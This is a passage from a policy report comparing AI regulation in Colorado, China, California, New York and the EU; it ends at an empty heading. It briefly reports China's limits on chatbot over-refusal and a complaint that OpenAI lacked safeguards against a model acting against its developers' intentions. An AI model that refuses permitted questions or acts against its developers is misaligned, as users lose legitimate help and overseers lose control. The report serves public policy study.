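Polis signed the law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that legislators should amend it to reduce the burden, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He soon formed a working group to propose changes.

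Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but legislators agreed only to delay the law. They moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

The working group then wrote a full replacement. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, described it as a shift from rules on how companies manage AI to rules on what they tell people. The draft proposed a start date of 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* listed other details that ended up in the new law, including a requirement to keep records for three years and a combined notice for credit decisions.

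### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. One of its main complaints was that the law would force developers to abandon objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice.

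The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts how states may treat people differently by race or sex. If a lender's software approved white applicants more often than Black applicants, for example, the lender could be liable. The department argued in the complaint that the lender would respond by adjusting the software until the gap closed, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" and the state presses companies to consider race in their decisions.

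The department also objected that the law did not count the use of a system to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" as algorithmic discrimination. It argued that this exemption permitted some discrimination while the law punished the rest. The Justice Department (2026) called such laws "woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

The argument about calibration depends on a broad reading of the law, which required reasonable care to avoid unlawful discrimination, not equal approval rates. A lender can also sometimes narrow a gap in approval rates without considering race, for instance by dropping a variable such as ZIP code if it adds little to predicting repayment. The objection to the exemption is stronger because it concerns the law's wording, though a court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest. The court has not ruled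 on either point.

Weiser and xAI jointly asked for a pause, and on 27 April the court ordered him not to start any enforcement, including investigations.

### The two laws compared

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, four days after the order, and passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored this one.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law | Result |
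|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Software that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision | Narrowed |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, though general discrimination law still applies | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | None | Dropped |
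| Report to attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Public statement on systems | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Information from developer to deployer | Included what the deployer needed for its impact assessment | Intended uses, known limits, types of training data, instructions | Narrowed |
| Notice before a decision | To the consumer | A prominent public notice is enough | Narrowed |
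| Notice after an adverse decision | Explanation, including the main reasons | Within 30 days: the decision, the software's role and the person's rights | Narrowed |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable", with standards for the reviewer | Kept, on different terms |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Kept |
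| Penalties | Fines of up to $20,000 per violation under consumer protection law | Same, but usually after 60 days to correct the violation, until 2030 | Narrowed |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Postponed |

The new law is broader than the old one in a few ways. Offering someone much worse terms counts as an adverse decision, even if the company doesn't reject the person. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a software vendor can't use its sales contract to pass that liability to customers. And it has no minimum company size, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts with California's rules.

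Its definition of covered software is also much wider than New York City's. A score counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The hotel chain that avoided New York's audit by giving its software 30% of the weight would therefore probably have to notify applicants in Colorado.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argued that the revision moves attention from the technology to its effects on people. That fairly describes the notices and reviews but not the other deletions, because the 2024 law's yearly checks already looked at whether a system was discriminating, which is an effect on people.

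### One loan application under each law

Suppose Ana applies to an online lender for a $12,000 loan. The lender's software gives her a low score, largely because her credit file wrongly lists an unpaid debt. An employee sees the score and turns her down.

Under the 2024 law, a lender using software to help decide a woman's loan application would have had to tell her before the decision and, if it refused her, give the main reasons. She could have corrected her data and, if technically feasible, appealed to a person. Under the 2026 law, a link on the application page is enough notice. Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role, and explain how she can find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of her data. She can have an incorrect debt removed but can't demand a different score. She can also ask for a review, if commercially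 reasonable, by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and doesn't simply defer to the software. Federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals, so the lender can put all this in one letter.

The two laws are about equally useful for Ana's problem. They differ if the debt was real and the software was biased. For example, the software might have approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of comparable Latino applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The 2024 law's yearly review should have alerted the lender to that gap, and if the lender concluded that the software was discriminating, it would have had to tell the attorney general. Under the 2026 law, the lender doesn't have to calculate the two rates. Ana could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but her letter would describe only her own case, and she would have no way to see the pattern.

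If Ana had applied to a bank, the 2024 law might not have helped her. It treated a bank as fully compliant if the bank's regulators examined it under similar rules on high-risk systems. The 2026 law has no general exemption for banks, so she would now have the same rights at a bank as at the online lender. Hospitals and insurers are largely exempt from the new duties in their main business.

### Why Colorado repealed the law

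Federal pressure is the most dramatic explanation for the repeal. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, criticised Colorado's law and told the Commerce Department to identify other burdensome ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so its force depended on the new task force's lawsuits and the threat to broadband funding. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought the intervention might be the start of preemption through litigation.

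Law firms and campaigners have explained the repeal differently. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) attributed it to years of industry criticism of the law's scope, cost and uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine credited both industry pushback and the xAI case. EPIC placed the repeal in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against state laws, and noted that Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* said only that the order had "complicated the landscape".

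The dates support the local explanation. Polis asked for changes when he signed the law, nineteen months before the executive order. Legislators postponed the law before the order, and the working group published a draft replacement before xAI sued. That draft already contained the main change, from preventing discrimination to disclosing the use of software, so the lawsuit can't account for that change.

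The lawsuit may still have affected the timing. Two earlier attempts at a rewrite had failed, and this one passed in eleven days, with large majorities, shortly after Weiser agreed not to enforce the old law. But legislators also had reason to hurry because the session was ending and the old law was due to apply within weeks. There is no public evidence that the threat to broadband funds changed any votes. Most likely, business opposition and a sympathetic governor produced the repeal, and the lawsuit made it harder for the law's defenders to hold out for more.

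### The attorney general's rules

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day its duties begin. Weiser's office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

Much of the dispute is about when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume material influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output about a person and the decision matched it. A company could rebut this by showing, for example, that its employee had independently reviewed substantial information. New York's rules contain no such presumption.

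The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because an employee who reaches the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons would trigger it (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). That is true, but only the employer has evidence of how the employee decided, so it makes sense for the employer to produce it. EPIC and two other consumer groups made the opposite complaint. In testimony, EPIC's Kara Williams said many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

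Business groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this statement does not bind future decisions. Weiser reaches his term limit in January 2027, so his successor will decide how much of the promise to keep.

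The legislature gave the department only $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028 the attorney general must report the number of cases filed and of companies given time to correct violations, which would make a lack of enforcement visible, as it never was in New York. But the subsection that contains both this reporting duty and the 60-day correction period expires on 1 January 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports.

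### What the court order means for the new law

The order of 27 April also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, which includes the 2026 law. Weiser cannot take action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and nothing in the order limits this protection to xAI. The order sets the deadline for that request at 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, although Davis Wright Tremaine thought it was 11 June. The court docket showed no request by 16 November.

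The duties could therefore apply for some time before anyone can enforce them. If Colorado adopted its rules on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could not act on any violation that occurred before 16 March, even after that date, so a lender that ignored Ana's request for a review in February would face no penalty under this law.

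The court could lift the order sooner, and the case may not last that long. EPIC noted that the repeal removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The order allows xAI to amend its complaint, but it would need a new argument against a law that mostly requires notices, corrections and reviews.

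## China's algorithm registry

Since March 2022, companies in China have had to file details of their algorithms with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and officials now also test many chatbots before the public can use them. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of the lists it publishes every two months. The CAC also acts against thousands of AI products a year, so China has the longest record of enforcement among these cases. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its AI Act before any company had to report to the attorney general under it.

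### Three rules and who they cover

The CAC and other ministries issued the three rules behind the registry as administrative regulations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. No legislature voted on them, and the process was quick as a result. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the draft of the first rule to 27 August 2021, its adoption to 31 December and its start to 1 March 2022. The EU AI Act took far longer. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other departments also set out a wider plan to build a system for governing algorithms in "about three years", according to an article translated by CSIS, a think tank in Washington.

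| Rule | In force | What it covers | Who may have to file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Software that selects, ranks, filters, generates or dispatches information for users | Providers |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual characters | Providers and the companies that supply their technology |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Chatbots, image generators and similar services for the public in mainland China | Providers |

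The rules overlap, so a chatbot usually falls under both the second and the third. The first covers short-video feeds and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders, as well as "generative or synthetic" algorithms. The second can apply to video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual pop idols, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun.

The duty to file applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", as Stanford's DigiChina project translates the first rule in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). These are services that people can use to express views to a wide audience, or that can move people to act together. None of the three rules defines these terms. A 2018 CAC regulation gives examples, including forums, chat groups, short video and live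 streaming, and also covers anything with a similar capacity. A payroll program would clearly not qualify, but officials have some discretion over less clear cases.

DigiChina's comparison of the first rule's draft and final texts shows that the final version added protections for older users and a ban on using algorithms for anticompetitive behaviour. But it dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels a platform attaches to people to decide what to show them.

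### How the generative AI rules softened in 2023

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version, which seven agencies issued that July, was considerably milder.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | No explicit exemption | Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public |
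| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these |
| After a bad answer | Provider must stop it recurring within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
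| Users' identity | Provider must collect real names | No such duty in this rule |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services with public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of its own |

Read literally, the draft would have outlawed every chatbot then in existence, since none could guarantee true answers. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for the fall of the Ming dynasty, its maker would have broken the rule. Under the final text, the maker would be in breach only if it had not taken effective measures to prevent such errors. The exemption covers a university laboratory that trains a model for its own research and a hospital that uses one internally to summarise notes.

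These changes count as weakening because they narrowed the text, although the accuracy duty had been impossible to meet. The CAC kept the requirements that mattered most to it, which are that generated content must reflect "core socialist values" and that the provider is responsible for that content as if it had produced it.

### One chatbot, two filings

A Chinese company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot will probably need two filings. The recommendation rule created the first, the algorithm filing. The company opens an account on a national website and submits its business licence and the name of the person responsible for algorithm security. It also describes how it assesses its algorithm and handles violations and emergencies, according to Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with filings.

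The company also has to name each training dataset and its source. It must state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) bases its account of these requirements on screenshots in the registry's user manual, because the public entries omit most of the details. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the CAC gets access to the code.

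If the documents are complete, the authorities must issue a filing number within 30 working days and publish the entry. The company must then show the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry. In practice the process takes about two months, including revisions requested by the CAC, according to a Beijing lawyer cited in Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*.

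The second filing, for the generative model, is much harder. The best account of it is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, who spent April to June 2024 interviewing Chinese lawyers with experience of the process. The Hangzhou company would deal with the Zhejiang provincial office of the CAC and submit a longer self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

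A technical standard sets out what the self-assessment must test. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in early 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country
- nine kinds of discrimination
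- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright
- seven violations of personal rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer, in sensitive services such as medical advice

The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. It then puts a random sample of at least 1,000 to the chatbot, which must answer 90% of them acceptably. If a set of 2,000 contained the minimum of 50 questions on sex discrimination, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and the chatbot could answer all 25 unacceptably and still pass.

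In a separate test, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

The company then creates test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test again, sometimes over several rounds. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others said those offices only forward documents to the central CAC, and some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced the work to third-party agencies. Once the CAC is satisfied, the service gets a second number and appears on the national list.

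The term "security assessment" in the rules also causes confusion. Since 2018, a general regulation has required services that can influence public opinion to assess their own security, and the recommendation rule also invokes that regulation. The April 2023 draft referred to this older procedure, which also involves the police. After the final text came out, the CAC ran the new model filing without the police, though some lawyers had at first nicknamed the filing "security assessment 2.0". One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies would "inevitably be confused" by having more than one such system.

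A smaller company that builds a product on another company's filed model faces a simpler process. For example, a travel website that sends users' questions to the Hangzhou company's model would only have to register with its local CAC office. The website must display the model's name and filing number, or its own registration number.

### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described this system in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that lawyers had seen many AI firms "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, which implies that they did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, co-author of the 2022 study of the registry, wrote that regulators had begun treating registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they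 were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

The wording of the law supports Zhang's view. Under the recommendation rule, a company files within ten working days after it starts providing the service, and the authorities must accept a complete set of documents. The generative AI rule refers back to that procedure, so on paper a company could launch a chatbot first and file later. One lawyer told Bit Wise that an applicant also cannot formally fail, because a company whose model falls short can change it and try again.

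Practice supports Sheehan's view. Officials get access to a model before launch, test it and can keep it offline until they are satisfied, which is how a licence works, whatever it is called. Being able to try again is of little help to a company that can't launch in the meantime. Bit Wise concluded that regulators could block products, and noted that some companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad first while they waited. A lawyer explained the mismatch between practice and formal law by saying, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

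Sheehan therefore seems right about public chatbots that run on a company's own model, while Zhang's description fits products that call a model already on the list. The second group has grown quickly since the 2024 interviews. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications and the CAC accepted 133 new filings, so nearly two-thirds of the newcomers took the easier route. Those applications all still depend on models that the CAC has vetted.

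The harder route may also have become faster. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs. One lawyer had told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications. By February 2026 Beijing's officials were offering companies one-to-one guidance and had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The filing is still a licence rather than a registration, but faster approval makes it less of a barrier.

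The CAC demanded a test before launch, relying on a rule that requires a form after launch. In most of the other cases in this report, including New York's, officials checked less than the legal text allowed.

### The regulator's own totals

Counts of Chinese AI "approvals" conflict because they mix up different lists. Algorithm filings under the synthetic media rule far outnumber generative model filings, which are harder to complete. Digital Watch reported one batch of 492 algorithm filings and a later one of 487, whereas only 190 generative models had completed their filing by August 2024. Local registrations are a third list, which the CAC's announcements keep separate from model filings.

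| Date | Generative AI services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from subtracting the additions made in 2025 from the totals at the end of that year, both given in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The rows for February and April add the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and in its entry for the following two months. The result matches the official totals for June and August in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026),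 so the series is at least consistent.

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The totals are cumulative and don't show how many services still operate. They also count services, so one company can appear several times.

The lists also include foreign companies. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Sabio's guide states that no wholly foreign-owned firm has ever completed an algorithm filing. These statements could both be true if foreign brands filed through partners or joint ventures. However, HP and the restaurant company Yum China also had algorithms approved, and Sabio offers to file for companies without a Chinese entity.

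### Campaigns and penalties, 2024 to 2026

The CAC enforces its rules mainly through campaigns lasting a few months, in which local offices and platforms look for particular kinds of violation. In November 2024 it began a campaign on recommendation algorithms. The targets included feeds that trap users in narrow interests, manipulated lists of trending topics, delivery times that put riders at risk, and higher prices for loyal customers. In April 2025 it began another campaign against the misuse of AI, which also targeted unfiled products. By June the CAC had reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products.

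The next AI campaign, which began in April 2026, was much larger. Models without the required filing or registration were first on its list of problems, ahead of weak content filters, tampering with training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. In the first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also deleted over six million items of content. The CAC did not publish how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing.

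The second phase concentrated on content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by early September officials had deleted another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Many of the targets would be unlawful or unwelcome in other countries too, such as fake disaster footage, impersonation with cloned faces and voices, and sexual chatbots that minors could reach. Others would not be, such as the accounts listed in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) that used AI to rewrite classic novels like *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lowbrow plots.

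Fines appear to be rare and small. Under the recommendation rule, a company that fails to file first gets a warning and a deadline. Only if it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, can the authorities suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most roughly $14,000. The CAC's published cases follow this pattern. In September 2026 it described ten recent ones on cybersecurity, personal data and AI, which Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reprinted. Six ended in fines, but neither of the two about generative AI did:

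- In Sichuan, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat offered AI chat and images without labelling its output or doing a security assessment. The authorities ordered it offline.
- In Jiangsu, a company ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several companies' models, also without an assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and deal strictly with those responsible.

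Removal is a heavier penalty for an app than a $14,000 fine, and the CAC can leave much of the enforcement to app stores. Huawei now checks for filings and labels before listing a generative AI product in its store. Because a public chatbot in a Chinese app store needs a filing number, the store can check for one without waiting for a complaint. This avoids the difficulty New York had with employers that posted nothing.

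### Content, information and the protection of users

The registry works best as a means of controlling content. Violations of core socialist values come first among the 31 risks, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security would be central to the official tests. The CAC measures its campaigns mostly by the number of items deleted and accounts closed. It also stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. During the 2026 campaign, officials in Zhejiang gave major platforms individual compliance advice, and those in Beijing told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material.

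The registry is more modest as a source of information for the state. The CAC can see who runs an influential algorithm, what data went into it and what risks the company admits to. At first, it was doubtful that CAC staff could use this information. In one meeting, ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language, according to a report that Sheehan and Du cite. But Sheehan and Du also expected the registry to give the CAC a "scaffolding" for further demands, and they were right. The CAC has since added the model filing, labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, and rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, which forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence. Its list for September and October 2026 included the first filing it has described as a human-like companion service.

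The recommendation rule's protections for users and workers are strong on paper. It lets users switch off personalised recommendations, bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, and tells platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. Platforms that offer no off switch can be fined under the rule, but it sets no penalty for breaches of the articles on prices and workers, which the same authorities must handle under whatever other laws apply. None of the ten cases from September 2026 or the 2026 campaign figures concerned prices or working conditions.

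The state may still have pressed platforms to treat riders better without a public case. Some of the earliest filings described measures to protect delivery workers, and platforms had reason to take the 2024 campaign seriously. But riders can't tell from the registry whether an algorithm has become fairer.

### What outsiders cannot verify

The public entries reveal very little. The CAC released the first 30 in August 2022. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm added up search, discussion and sharing figures and multiplied the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du observed that anyone could have guessed this. The CAC does not publish the self-assessments or full lists of training data it receives, whereas the EU's database of high-risk systems is meant to be largely public.

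The CAC also publishes only completed filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing, according to Bit Wise. The rest may have failed, been waiting or never applied. Sixty of the 305 came from research institutions, which would have been exempt if they planned no public launch. Because the CAC does not list pending or abandoned applications, outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the filing is a licence.

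Outsiders also cannot check the tests. The standard shows what companies must ask their models, but the CAC has not published what its own testers ask or how often they overrule a company's results. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on basic points of procedure, and those interviews are now more than two years old. The CAC usually does not name the companies it punishes, so readers can tell that officials checked and penalised thousands of AI services, but not whether they chose the right ones.

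## Rules for frontier models in California, New York, Washington and the EU

No American or European law requires a government test before a company releases a frontier model, whereas in China officials test many chatbots before the public can use them. Developers in the US and EU test their own models, and the rules mostly cover what they must write down, publish and report. In the US, some of these rules come from the states and some from the federal government in Washington.

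| Rule | Announced | Enacted | Applicable | Checked | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting duty on large training runs | October 2023 | October 2023, by executive order | January 2024 to January 2025 | Pilot survey in 2024 | No |
| Commerce Department rule on the same duty | September 2024 | Never | – | – | – |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | – | – | – |
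| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No check made public | No penalty made public |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | – | – |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | During the 2022–2023 negotiations | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | From 24 August 2026 | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Not a law | First deadline 31 December 2026 | – | – |

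### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed the first binding American duty on frontier models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

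The order only required companies to report. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the company had to tell the government but could still release the model.

The reporting duty applied from late January 2024. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers and in September proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the threshold. It had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. His administration could still have completed the rule under the Defense Production Act, but did not. The government never published what companies had reported.

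The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the order, and California and New York both used it in their bills. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties for models but none of California's. California's current law also counts computing that a developer uses to modify a model after initial training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

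### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
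| Liability | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms"; attorney general can sue for damages | No duty of care; liability only for breaking the disclosure, reporting and whistleblower rules |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training begins | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
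| Published safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, and the developer must follow it |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

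Under SB 1047, if a model had helped someone attack a power grid and cause at least $500 million in damage, a court would have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. Under SB 53, the court would ask whether the developer had published its own safety framework, followed it and described its risks honestly, so a developer with a weak framework could still comply. Neither bill would stop victims from bringing ordinary negligence claims.

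The penalties also differ. If a large company spent $400 million on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But SB 1047's larger fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, so SB 53 may punish a missing document more heavily.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53 doesn't really address that objection, since it keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The bills differ more in what they require of developers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic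 gave it only guarded support after amendments, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

The frameworks that several companies published in 2024 were voluntary, and the companies could abandon them at will. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, and breaking a commitment in it violates state law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

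The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, tested that provision within six weeks. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework, the first time it had done so. According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

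OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the wording as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. The company said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any case, settlement or fine under SB 53 since.

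The complaint was plausible, but outsiders can't easily judge it. The most natural reading of the public framework seems closer to the Midas Project's than to OpenAI's, but OpenAI wrote the text, knows what it meant and ran the tests of how long the model could work alone. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite an awkward sentence for next time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The complaint did at least show that outsiders can use the law. The Midas Project needed only two public documents, whereas New York City's job applicants couldn't complain about hiring software they had never heard of.

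### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, just over a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. She did so only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. They passed the amendments in early 2026, and she signed them in March.

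| | Bill passed, June 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
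| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The amendments weakened the bill considerably by removing its ban on risky releases, which was its only limit on what a company could do with a model. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The resulting law is largely the same as California's but has a shorter deadline for incident reports. Neither law requires an outside audit.

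The new office could still matter more than the size of the fines. Developers must file a statement with it and contribute to its costs, so it has its own income and a list of the companies it supervises. New York City's consumer agency had no such income or list when it began enforcing the hiring law. No one can judge the office's work until the developers' duties begin in January, and a federal law displacing state rules on AI development could end those duties early.

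### The White House accord

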